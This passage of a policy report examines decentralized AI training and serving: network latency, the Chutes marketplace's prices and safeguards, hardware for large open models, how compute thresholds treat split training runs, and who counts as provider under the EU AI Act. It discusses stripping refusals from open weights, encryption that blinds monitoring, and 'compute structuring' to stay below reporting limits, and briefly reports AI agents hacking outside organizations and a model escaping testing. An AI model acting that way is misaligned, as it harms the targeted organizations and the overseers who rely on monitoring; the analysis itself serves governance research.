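Increasing bandwidth tenfold barely changes how fast the model generates text, but placing the machines closer together triples the speed. Network delays add up because the model must finish each token before it can start the next. A prompt's tokens are all known in advance, so the machines can send them to each other together.

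Borzunov and colleagues measured the same effect with BLOOM on three servers. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second lowered the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second. Adding a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds lowered it to 1.23. Each token then took 0.21 seconds longer, about the time of four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds. With twelve smaller servers, the same delay cut the speed by more than half, from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens per second.

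In a real-world test, fourteen servers in Europe and North America produced 0.83 tokens per second. This is slower than most people read, but a single graphics card would produce at most 0.18 tokens per second, because it would have to reload the weights from ordinary memory for every token.

Developers can reduce the waiting. In speculative decoding, a small model on the user's machine predicts several tokens ahead, and the chain checks them all in one pass. Mesh LLM's developers report that this made code generation 38% faster when the large model accepted three-quarters of the predictions. A chain can also work on other users' tokens while one user's token is in transit, so delay limits the speed of each reply more than the chain's total output.

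Mesh LLM can avoid the chain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts", for each token. Each machine stores the shared parts of the model, the most-used experts and a selection of the rest, and answers requests on its own. It doesn't use the experts stored only on other machines, so its answers may differ from those of the full model.

### Chutes, a marketplace with a company in front

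Chutes, a subnet of Bittensor, is a marketplace where independent owners supply much of the hardware and earn the subnet's tokens. Customers, however, deal with an ordinary company. Under Chutes' *Terms of Service* (2026), Chutes Global Corp., registered in Delaware, provides the website, the gateway that receives requests, the accounts and the billing. Customers pay by card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency, including Bittensor's TAO.

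The machine owners have no contract with the company. According to Chutes' *Data Processing Agreement* (2026), the company controls them by technical means. It checks signed evidence from the hardware before work begins, admits only approved software and removes machines that fail random tests. It also obtains dedicated GPU capacity from infrastructure companies.

Chutes may forward requests for some of its models, which it calls Standard Models, to an outside company with its own data centers, possibly in Asia, instead of running them on the network. Its other models, labeled "Confidential Compute" and marked TEE, run in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that are meant to keep the machine's owner from seeing the data. A customer who lets Chutes choose the model automatically may get either kind.

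Chutes' *Pricing* lists ten featured models, all of them confidential and all with open weights. These are some of the prices, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.039 | 1.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.25 | 3.95 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.85 | 9.50 |

A 10,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer from Kimi K3, the most expensive of the ten, costs about 2.8 cents. Customers can also run their own model on a dedicated chip for $2.25 an hour plus a $6.75 fee.

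Usage figures are much less certain. TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* gives the company's own peak figure as about 160 billion tokens in one day. OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among many hosts, publishes an outside count. Own Your Mind, a small independent site, found that Chutes' traffic on OpenRouter peaked at 42 billion tokens a day in February 2026 and had fallen to about 6.8 billion by spring. OpenRouter carries only part of Chutes' traffic, so these counts do not disprove the company's figure, but they are the better evidence of a decline. Chutes' home page advertises "trillions of tokens per month", which would require at least 67 billion a day.

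Even the company's peak is small by industry standards. Fireworks AI, a conventional host of open models, handles 13 trillion tokens a day, about 80 times that peak, according to *Inference Platforms* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital.

Newly created tokens paid for part of the growth. TAO Daily reports that, at the peak, these payments gave Chutes access to servers with Nvidia's H200 chips at around $0.77 an hour. Offers at that price have largely disappeared, and the company now aims to close the gap between its revenue and what miners receive. *Last Week in Chutes* (Agar, 2026) gives the company's own figure for July 2026, a record $340,000 in revenue per trillion tokens processed, or 34 cents per million. At that rate, a day as busy as the peak would bring in about $54,000.

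### What it takes to run a leading open model

Kimi K3, which Chutes already sells, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as Covenant-72B. Moonshot, a Chinese company, built K3 and published the weights, so the network could offer it without training anything. A network can therefore serve models as good as the best published weights, however slowly decentralized training progresses. Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

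Memory is the main obstacle to running models of this class. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts, of which the model selects 16 for each token. Only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, but the selection keeps changing, so the hardware needs quick access to all the experts. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes even at roughly 4 bits per weight, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*.

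Others have run Kimi K3 on far less hardware. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses the experts to 2.5 bits per weight, which lets the model fit on one server with eight H200s. At that precision, 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 875 gigabytes. KOCPC's *Open-Source Startup Runs 2.8-Trillion-Parameter Kimi K3 Locally* (2026) reports a run on a single Mac Studio, an Apple desktop computer, "with trade-offs". The model's files are far larger than a Mac Studio's memory, so the report is better evidence that K3 can run on one at all than that it could serve customers from one.

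Somewhat smaller models already run on desktop hardware at a useful speed. NVIDIA (2026) ran the full GLM 5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, on eight linked DGX Spark desktop computers with 1 terabyte of memory in total. In an online discussion of *Mesh LLM*, one of the project's developers reported running GLM 5.2 on two Mac Studios connected by ordinary office cabling, with most weights reduced to about 2 bits each. The developer said that splitting a model works quite well between machines in the same metropolitan area but is not very fast over global connections.

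| Model | Size of the weights | Hardware | Speed for one user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 terabytes | At least 64 accelerators (recommended) | – | iGeeksBlog |
| Kimi K3, experts at 2.5 bits | About 0.9 terabytes | One server with eight H200s | – | QuantTrio |
| GLM 5.3, at about 4 bits | 470 gigabytes | Eight DGX Sparks | 31 tokens per second | NVIDIA |
| GLM 5.2, mostly at about 2 bits | Under 384 gigabytes | Two Mac Studios | About 10 tokens per second | Mesh LLM discussion |

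A chain of gaming computers is a poor way to run the largest of these models. It would take at least 65 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each to hold K3's published files. With one card per machine and a one-way delay of 20 milliseconds per link, each token would spend 1.3 seconds in transit. Networks are more likely to serve such models from single servers, as marketplaces do, or from a few large machines close together. These servers are still small by the standards of compute governance. Eight H200s compute about as fast as eight H100s, which is half the cluster size at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require registration.

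### Which safeguards survive

Every request to an ordinary hosted service passes through one company, which can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, block requests and keep records for later investigation. A public mesh has no such company, although Chutes does.

| Safeguard | Chutes, confidential model | Chutes, Standard Model | Public Mesh LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Username, payment details and sanctions screening; the company can close accounts | The same | No account; a cryptographic key identifies each machine |
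| Usage monitoring | Times, models and token counts; no advance review of content | The same, and an outside host may scan the content | Nobody sees all requests |
| Refusal of requests | The model's own training | The model's training and any filters the outside host applies | The model's own training |
| Records after an incident | Usage data for 24 months, internet addresses for 90 days | The same, and flagged content for up to two years at the outside host | Whatever each machine's owner keeps |
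| Who can read prompts | By design, neither the machine's owner nor, with end-to-end encryption, Chutes | The outside host's staff and systems | The owner of a machine that runs the model or its first layers |

Chutes does little to check users' identities. According to its developer instructions, a new user needs only a username and receives a 32-character code as a password. Under its *Privacy Policy*, Chutes can collect legal names where the law requires it. The company also screens payment addresses and locations against sanctions lists, and it can suspend an account immediately. Unlike someone banned by the developer of a closed model, a user banned from Chutes can still run the same model elsewhere, because the model is open.

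A model keeps its refusals in both designs because they are part of the weights, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune it to answer dangerous requests and then offer the altered version. Chutes lets customers publish their own models without prior review, though it can take them down. On a public mesh, each owner decides which model to load.

Encryption weakens monitoring further. In Chutes' end-to-end mode, the user's device encrypts the prompt, and only the protected area of the serving machine can decrypt it. The gateway passes on the encrypted text, along with a usage summary for billing. This protects customers from the strangers who own the hardware, but it also keeps the company from noticing when someone asks for help with a weapon. Under a court order, the company could hand over only encrypted text. Content checks are therefore strongest for the Standard Models that Chutes sends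 to conventional hosts and weakest for the part of the service that runs on strangers' machines.

Chutes promises to notify business customers of a security incident within 72 hours where feasible, but this promise covers breaches of personal data and would not apply to harmful use of a model.

The protection of confidential models also depends partly on trust in Chutes. Agar wrote in July 2026 that Chutes was still building tools to let outsiders determine for themselves which software a genuine machine should be running, instead of relying on values that Chutes publishes. In March 2026, Chutes also offered a 25% discount to customers willing to give up their privacy by using a separate address that recorded prompts and answers for research with Harvard.

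When a model is split across a chain of servers, the owner of the first server can still read the prompt. That server receives each token's embedding, a list of numbers, and the owner can match it to a token using the embedding table, which is public for an open model. The owner of the last server can apply the model's public output table to the final activations and predict the answer. Borzunov and colleagues warn that servers with the first layers may recover users' data, and advise people with sensitive material to use only servers they trust or to set up a private network.

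Mesh LLM encrypts traffic between machines, which protects it from eavesdroppers on the network but not from the owners of the machines that do the computing. A prompt may also reach more machines than the user expects. If a text-only model receives an image, Mesh LLM gets a description from another machine, and if a small model's answer is uncertain, it queries two other models. The developer in the online discussion said the project had no good answer yet to either the privacy problem or participants who tamper with activations, and recommended a private mesh of trusted machines.

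Some groups choose a private arrangement from the start. *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* (Belshaw and Watson, 2026) describes a planned session with SwarmLLM, which splits one model among devices that join a shared "room" with a short code. SwarmLLM needs no accounts, and its makers promise that participants' words stay in the room. The people in the room know whose machines handle their prompts, but no outside company can monitor what they ask or cut them off.

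## Does spreading a training run over many sites hide it from regulators?

Spreading a training run over many sites does little to hide a large company or an open network. It does much more to hide a developer who wants to stay unseen and can make do with far less computing power than the leading companies use. In every case the legal duties may still apply in full, because the main thresholds are based on the number of operations, regardless of where the chips are.

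### What the rules count

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, bases its threshold on "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". California's SB 53 counts the "quantity of computing power" that went into a model. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill posted by Representative Trahan's office, uses nearly the same words and the same figure of 10^26 operations. None of these definitions refers to a building or a network, so a developer that divides a run among ten sites has the same duties as one that uses a single site.

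Executive Order 14110 also used total operations to determine which models companies had to report. Its hardware test was narrower: a reportable cluster was "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected" by fast links, meaning that each machine could reach every other over such links, directly or through other machines (Federal Register, 2023).

Sites that exceeded the limit only when combined therefore did not have to be reported as clusters, though the separate reporting rule for training runs still applied. The gap was wider for rented hardware. The order told cloud companies to report foreign customers training models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, a model counted only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster, again defined as machines in a single data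 center. A foreign customer's run across several data centers could have gone unreported under this rule, however much computation it used.

Rules on hardware are still useful, because they give warning. A cluster exactly at the order's limit of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% of its peak speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about a month:

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

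A government that knows about the cluster knows who could start such a run. It can also check the total that the company later reports against what it knows about the cluster.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have reported every quarter, including on runs and clusters planned for the next six months, and the department thought at most 15 companies were large enough to be affected. The proposal dropped the single-data-center wording but raised the link-speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Campuses joined by very fast private fiber might then have counted as one cluster, although the text still used the term "data center networking" and did not specify whether long-distance lines qualified. Sites using low-communication training would have counted separately because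 they can use links well below the threshold. Streaming DiLoCo, for example, needs only 1 to 5 gigabits per second in simulations. The rule remained a proposal, and the order behind it is no longer in force.

| Rule | What it measures | Effect of dividing a run among sites |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, SB 53 and the Frontier Act bill | Total operations used to train the model | None |
| Executive Order 14110, reports on models | Total operations | None |
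| Executive Order 14110, reports on clusters | Speed of the machines in one data center | Each site counts separately |
| Executive Order 14110, interim test for cloud reports | Total operations, on a cluster in one data center | The run may fall outside the test |
| Commerce Department proposal, clusters | Speed of machines joined by links above 300 gigabits per second | Sites count together only if fast enough links join them |

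### A company that links its own campuses

Epoch AI's study of a 10-gigawatt training run indicates how much of such a project outsiders could see. Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The company training the model would build a data center near each plant and connect the sites with 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

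The sites would use ordinary data parallelism and exchange a full set of gradients after every batch, about every five seconds. To finish each exchange in a quarter of a second, neighboring sites would need a connection of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Epoch AI puts the cost of this network at $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers. The servers would cost another $150 billion.

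A company could hardly do this quietly. In the United States, a request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process, and all 23 sites exceed 200 megawatts. Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power from gas, but then they need an air-quality permit for the turbines. The fiber would cross state lines and need its own permits. Companies also announce such plans. Microsoft has said it wants to link its data centers for "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions".

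Dividing the run also doesn't make each site small. The smallest of the 23 would have room for about 110,000 GPUs, 3% of the total. At the study's overall pace of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, this site would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a day and pass California's threshold within a week. It would also have met the cluster definition in Executive Order 14110 several times over. That definition left out groups of medium-sized sites, but a company building at the frontier would have trouble keeping its sites that small.

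Fiber is the least dependable of these signs. Epoch AI assumed full synchronization after every batch, but a company using DiLoCo could train with far less fiber capacity. The buildings and their power supply would stay the same, because low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips needed.

Epoch AI already tracks data centers using public evidence. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that how much power the computers inside can use. For one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two fans each, the estimate was 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated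 in a permit. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, with some exceptions. Most of the entries are in the United States, though Epoch AI is adding sites elsewhere. Its *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site in China.

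The method has two weaknesses that matter for regulation. First, it can miss sites below about 100 megawatts, and the figures in Epoch AI's own 10-gigawatt scenario imply that a 100-megawatt site could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, five times California's threshold. Governments can search harder than a research group. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw only about 12 megawatts before cooling. Second, an image of a data center does not show who is renting it or whether it is working on the same model as a site in another state.

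A regulator therefore still depends on the company to declare its runs, but can check what it declares. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the European Commission, describe two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model, and suggest comparing them. Epoch AI's scenario has the numbers for both. Its GPUs have a combined peak of 2 × 10^22 operations per second and run at 30% of that for 100 days. The model uses 4 trillion parameters for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens:

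- from the hardware: 2 × 10^22 × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^28 FLOP
- from the model: 6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP

If a company declared the model but left out half of the sites, the two results would differ by a factor of two. The check is still possible when a run is spread over many sites, but it takes more work because the regulator has to know which sites took part and for how long.

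### An open network

A network that recruits strangers has to tell them that it exists, what hardware they need and how to join. Bittensor also publishes accounts, scores and earnings on its blockchain. Participants need at least the part of the model they work on, so anyone who joins can see some of what the network is building.

In some respects, regulators know more about such a run than about one at a leading company. They can calculate the training compute of Covenant-72B from its published parameter count and the amount of text it trained on, figures that leading companies often don't publish. Such figures can be inexact, as in Gauntlet's 2025 experiment, but an error of a factor of two would matter only for a model close to a regulatory threshold. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute set as the European threshold.

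The participants are harder to identify than the project. A blockchain account is a cryptographic key, which need not reveal its owner's name or country. Satellite images would not reveal the participants' machines either, since a peer in Covenant-72B could be a single server with eight chips. The connection speeds suggest that many peers rented their servers. In those cases, the cloud company would know who its customer was but might not know what the customer was training.

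The regulator's difficulty is then deciding who must answer for a model that everyone can see. Kryś and colleagues expect this to become acute if networks lose their remaining central coordinators, because a fully peer-to-peer network might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Today's networks still have teams that choose the model, write the software and announce the results. Epoch AI also forecasts that these networks are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies for the rest of this decade.

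### A developer that wants to stay unseen

These projects chose to operate openly, but low-communication training works just as well without openness. A developer could use the same methods on rented hardware without telling anyone.

A developer could try to avoid government oversight by dividing a training run into smaller workloads that run in parallel at different cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues call this *compute structuring*, after the banking term for breaking up a large sum of money into amounts too small for the bank to report. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. If the customer's share of the run is too small to report, these records may not show that other companies are hosting the rest. Executive Order 14110 had the same problem, since it would have required each cloud company to report only on its own transactions.

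*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a cloud company can fairly easily detect a run spread over several of its own data centers, because it has a single view of all its sites. According to the paper, customers probably could not spread a run among enough separate companies to hide it. The paper estimates that they would need more than ten, and finding that many with enough capacity would be hard even without having to avoid notice. It adds that the number would grow with the size of training runs. That is true for a developer trying to keep up with the frontier, but not for one that only wants to pass a fixed legal threshold, because that amount of computation stays the same while chips get faster and more companies rent them out.

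Kryś and colleagues suggest that the volume of data leaving a group of chips, and the addresses it goes to, might reveal a divided run, but they expect detection to be difficult unless cloud companies compare records. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, are more hopeful. They designed a detection method around what cloud companies can realistically observe, tested it against a range of possible evaders and judged it "probably both feasible and practical to implement", though they also discuss changes in AI workloads that could defeat it. The method relies on cloud companies, so it would not detect a developer that owns its chips.

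Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a modelling study of hardware outside the cloud, finds that a determined developer could exceed present and proposed compute thresholds using hardware below the proposed registration limits, though the cost rises steeply with scale.

People may be more likely than satellites to expose a hidden training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a large hidden network would need technicians for setup and repairs at so many sites that the developer could never be sure everyone would stay silent. The argument is persuasive for a very large network but weaker for a small one with a few trusted staff. It also assumes a treaty that does not exist, one that rewards people for coming forward and has already accounted for most of the world's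 AI chips.

### Why experts disagree about secrecy

*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a March 2025 article in the news outlet Transformer, argues that governments should still be able to track frontier training after it spreads to many sites. It relies largely on the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who consider fears of hidden training overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even if they combine several sites. A government could track their chip purchases, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of compute. Anyone secretly building a network of data centers would also have to connect the sites, and large fiber projects are easy to notice. The article quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fiber deals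 worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers.

Dean Ball reached nearly the opposite conclusion in late 2024 in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his policy newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball considered proposals to make data centers verify the identity of customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute. He argued that publishing that amount would show anyone who wanted to avoid the checks how much they could rent from each data center. He did not expect OpenAI or other leading companies to do this "in the current market dynamic", but asked what would happen "if some other actor did".

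The two pieces assume different scales and motives. Transformer considers frontier training, which needs so many chips that very few organizations can take part, and most of those are public companies or well-known suppliers with much to lose from being caught. Ball considers a developer with a reason to avoid a fixed compute threshold. The European threshold is already only a fiftieth of the training compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so a developer could be far too small for Transformer's argument to apply and still be above the legal threshold. Dividing the run would make it less likely that anyone found out, but the developer would still have its duties under the AI Act.

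Ball was unsure whether training could work across data centers with different owners or across different types of chips. Covenant-72B has since been trained across separately owned data centers, and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo has mixed two generations of chips, though both were far below frontier scale. These results make the scenario more plausible and weaken Transformer's argument about fiber. The Transformer article itself warned that reinforcement learning might reduce the need for large facilities and fast links. Its argument about ownership has held up better, because no training method has removed the need for chips. But that argument describes what a government *could* monitor, and when the United States revoked Executive Order 14110, it ended the order's requirement that companies report their large clusters.

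Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. In the most sceptical argument Ansari cites, the researcher Mueller calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and concludes that governing it would require total control over computing infrastructure. That conclusion is too strong for frontier models, where watching a dozen companies would cover most of what matters, but it is closer to the truth for models that need only a small fraction of frontier compute.

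*The Closing Window* (2026) states that a training threshold works only if two conditions hold: advanced models require large, monitored clusters, and no model that a developer can train below the threshold is dangerous. Distributed training weakens the first condition, and better algorithms weaken the second because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. A regulator could monitor smaller clusters too, but would then have to inspect many more organizations, most of which would be doing nothing the rules were meant to catch.

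## Who counts as the provider when a network builds or serves the model?

Covenant AI, the company that organized the Covenant-72B training run and published the model under its own name, is likely the model's provider under European law. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on this or on any other decentralized model. American frontier laws do not apply to Covenant-72B, because its training used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of their 10^26 threshold. They would matter for a much larger network, whose developer could also be harder to identify.

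### What the definitions require

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". Article 3(3), quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), counts any individual, legal entity, public agency or "other body" as a provider if it develops a model, or has someone else develop one, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing on the market means supplying the model for the first time for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free.

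A provider therefore does not have to be a company. An individual can be one, and "other body" seems broad enough to include an unincorporated group, though this interpretation is not settled. A provider also does not have to own chips, do the training itself or be located in Europe. It does not need revenue, but the requirement of commercial activity might exclude hobbyists who release a model with no business behind it.

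Under the American laws, coverage depends on who trained the model. California's law covers entities that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York follows California here. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, *SB0315*, defines a frontier developer as "a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized".

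One difference in wording could matter to a network. California's definition adds that the developer "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, so someone who supplied a twentieth of a run could argue that they never used 10^26 operations. A coordinator might try the same defense, since the chips belonged to other people, but it would be weak because companies that rent chips from a cloud provider also use computing power they do not own. The Illinois bill avoids the problem by tying the computing power to the model's training rather than to the person.

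California's $500 million revenue test for "large" frontier developers combines the previous year's revenue of a developer and its affiliates. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. Independent hardware owners in an open network would probably not be affiliates of the company that coordinates them.

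| Requirement | Provider (EU AI Act) | Frontier developer (state laws) | Large frontier developer (state laws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registered company or other legal person | No; individuals and "other bodies" count | No; "person" in American statutes normally includes associations and partnerships | The same |
| Control over the training | Must develop the model or have it developed | Must train the model or initiate its training | The same; control also decides whose revenue counts |
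| Revenue | None, but the activity must be commercial | None | Above $500 million in California and New York |
| Release of the model | Yes, on the EU market | No, though some duties begin at release | No |

Release matters in the United States too, but only for the timing of some duties. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to a third party (Mayer Brown, 2025). The report must include a way for people to contact the developer, so a network would at least have to decide who responds to them.

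### The Commission's test for general-purpose models

The AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but does not say how to measure this. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative test, under which a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission chose the compute threshold because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

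Covenant-72B used nearly five times that amount and generates text, so it meets the test. Pluralis-8B, at 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, falls below the threshold. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually capable model below it may be. Covenant-72B's scores on school subjects, science and mathematics make it hard to argue that it is a narrow model.

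The guidelines also cover a collaborative or consortium that has a model developed by different individuals or organizations and places it on the market. The provider is "usually" the coordinator, but might be the collaborative itself, and the Commission says it must decide case by case. This is the closest example in the guidelines to decentralized training, although they do not mention blockchains or anonymous contributors.

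Someone who modifies an existing model can also become a provider. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Covenant-72B, that works out as follows:

4.8 × 10^23 / 3 = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP
1.6 × 10^23 / (6 × 72.7 billion parameters) ≈ 370 billion tokens

Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only 14.8 billion tokens to make the chat version. If an unrelated company had done this fine-tuning, the compute used would have been far below the threshold for becoming a provider. The same rule would apply to a network like INTELLECT-2's, which used reinforcement learning to improve a model that Alibaba had trained. The network's organizer would become the provider of the new version only if the extra training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the organizer could neither learn nor estimate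 that amount, the threshold would instead be a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission enforces these duties and says it will do so based on the guidelines. A year later, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10^23 as the current figure. Its account of the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, lists new deadlines and a ban on certain image generators but no change to the definition of a model provider.

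### Covenant-72B, participant by participant

Writing training software does not make a company a provider. Google invented DiLoCo but did not develop the models that other people trained with it. Besides writing code, Covenant AI planned and adjusted the run, fine-tuned the result and published the weights, and the model carries its name. Even if the peers did most of the development, Covenant AI had the model developed, which is enough under Article 3(3).

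Covenant AI's activity is better read as commercial. The company could dispute this because it gives the model away, but free supply can be commercial under the Act, and this run took place inside a system that paid its participants in tradable tokens. Some of the paper's authors work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, but the Commission's example of a consortium still suggests that the coordinator is the provider.

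The validator chose whose updates entered the model, which gave it real influence over the model's development, perhaps more than any hardware owner. But a validator that does not release the model under its own name does not meet the second half of the European definition of a provider. Its role would matter more if the coordinator denied having control, because the choice of updates would help show who was actually running the project.

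The hardware owners are not providers, because they did not place the model on the market. They correspond to the individuals and organizations in the Commission's example that develop the model for the collaborative. At least 70 peers contributed, and the batch sizes imply that a peer accepted in every round would have supplied about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the total. The size of a peer's share doesn't determine whether it is a provider, since the 10^23 FLOP test applies to the whole model.

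A peer could lose this position by acting on its own. Every peer in Covenant-72B held a full copy of the weights during training, so any of them could have published an unfinished version under its own name. That peer would have met the release condition but developed only part of the model, a case the guidelines don't cover.

Token holders can influence a subnet's scores and pay, but this does not amount to releasing a model. A passive holder fits the definition of a provider about as poorly as a shareholder in an ordinary AI company does. A group of holders that voted on the model's design and its release would fit better, because it might be the "collaborative" in the Commission's example.

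Under the guidelines, if one party develops a model and uploads it to a repository that another party hosts, the developer is the provider. Hugging Face, which hosts the Covenant-72B weights for download, is therefore not the model's provider. Cloudflare has an even weaker connection to the model, since it only stored the updates that peers exchanged during training.

### The open-source exemption

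Covenant AI released the weights under an Apache license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. This probably qualifies the model for the AI Act's open-source exemption, under which the provider does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU.

The provider's two remaining duties are to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content used for training. Lidin and colleagues name the main dataset and give the proportions of the final mixture, which is more than many companies disclose. But the Commission has its own template for the summary, so a paragraph in a research paper may not be enough.

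The exemption depends on the license, what the provider publishes and how it earns money. A license that forbids commercial use or requires large users to buy a separate license does not qualify. The provider must also publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use.

The rule on money matters most for token networks. Under the guidelines, a provider loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own platform and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there. Requiring people to provide personal data has much the same effect, unless the provider uses the data only for security. A provider can still sell optional services as long as the model itself remains free.

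Covenant AI's peers earned tokens for supplying computation, and people who download the model pay nothing. The natural reading is that paying suppliers is not monetizing the model. Under the guidelines, monetization includes more than charging a price, so a stricter regulator could argue that a team profits from a free model if its release raises the price of tokens the team holds. But in all of the guidelines' examples, the user has to give something up. No authority has applied the rule to tokens.

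A network that plans to repay its contributors from users' fees has a reason to withhold the weights, because competitors could otherwise serve the model without sharing their income. If it withholds them and sells access, though, it loses the exemption. Long hopes payment will attract far more hardware than volunteers could supply, but it may also lead networks away from open release and toward the same paperwork as an ordinary company.

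### Enforcement so far

Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026, seven months after the duties for new general-purpose models took effect. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A small company could therefore face a fine far larger than its yearly income.

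The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the office expects providers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission has not published the full list. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any decentralized project received one.

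The first disputes are about models that nobody had released. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing. Huxiu's article argues that the Act has a gap here, because its definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues instead that a model may fall under the Act even if the public never gets it. The guidelines partly support this view, since they count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a service for others.

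This dispute matters to open networks because they give out copies of an unfinished model from the first day. If some peers are in the EU, the coordinator is arguably already supplying the model there. The stronger reading is that sending weights to peers for training is part of development. SB 53 is clearer on this point, since its definition of deployment excludes sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Publishing checkpoints for anyone to download is different. Lidin and colleagues released intermediate versions as well as the final one, and a project that does this while training continues could become a provider before the run is over.

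### The same network at 10^26 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. It would exceed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The open-source exemption would then no longer apply, and the provider would have added duties, including protecting the model against theft.

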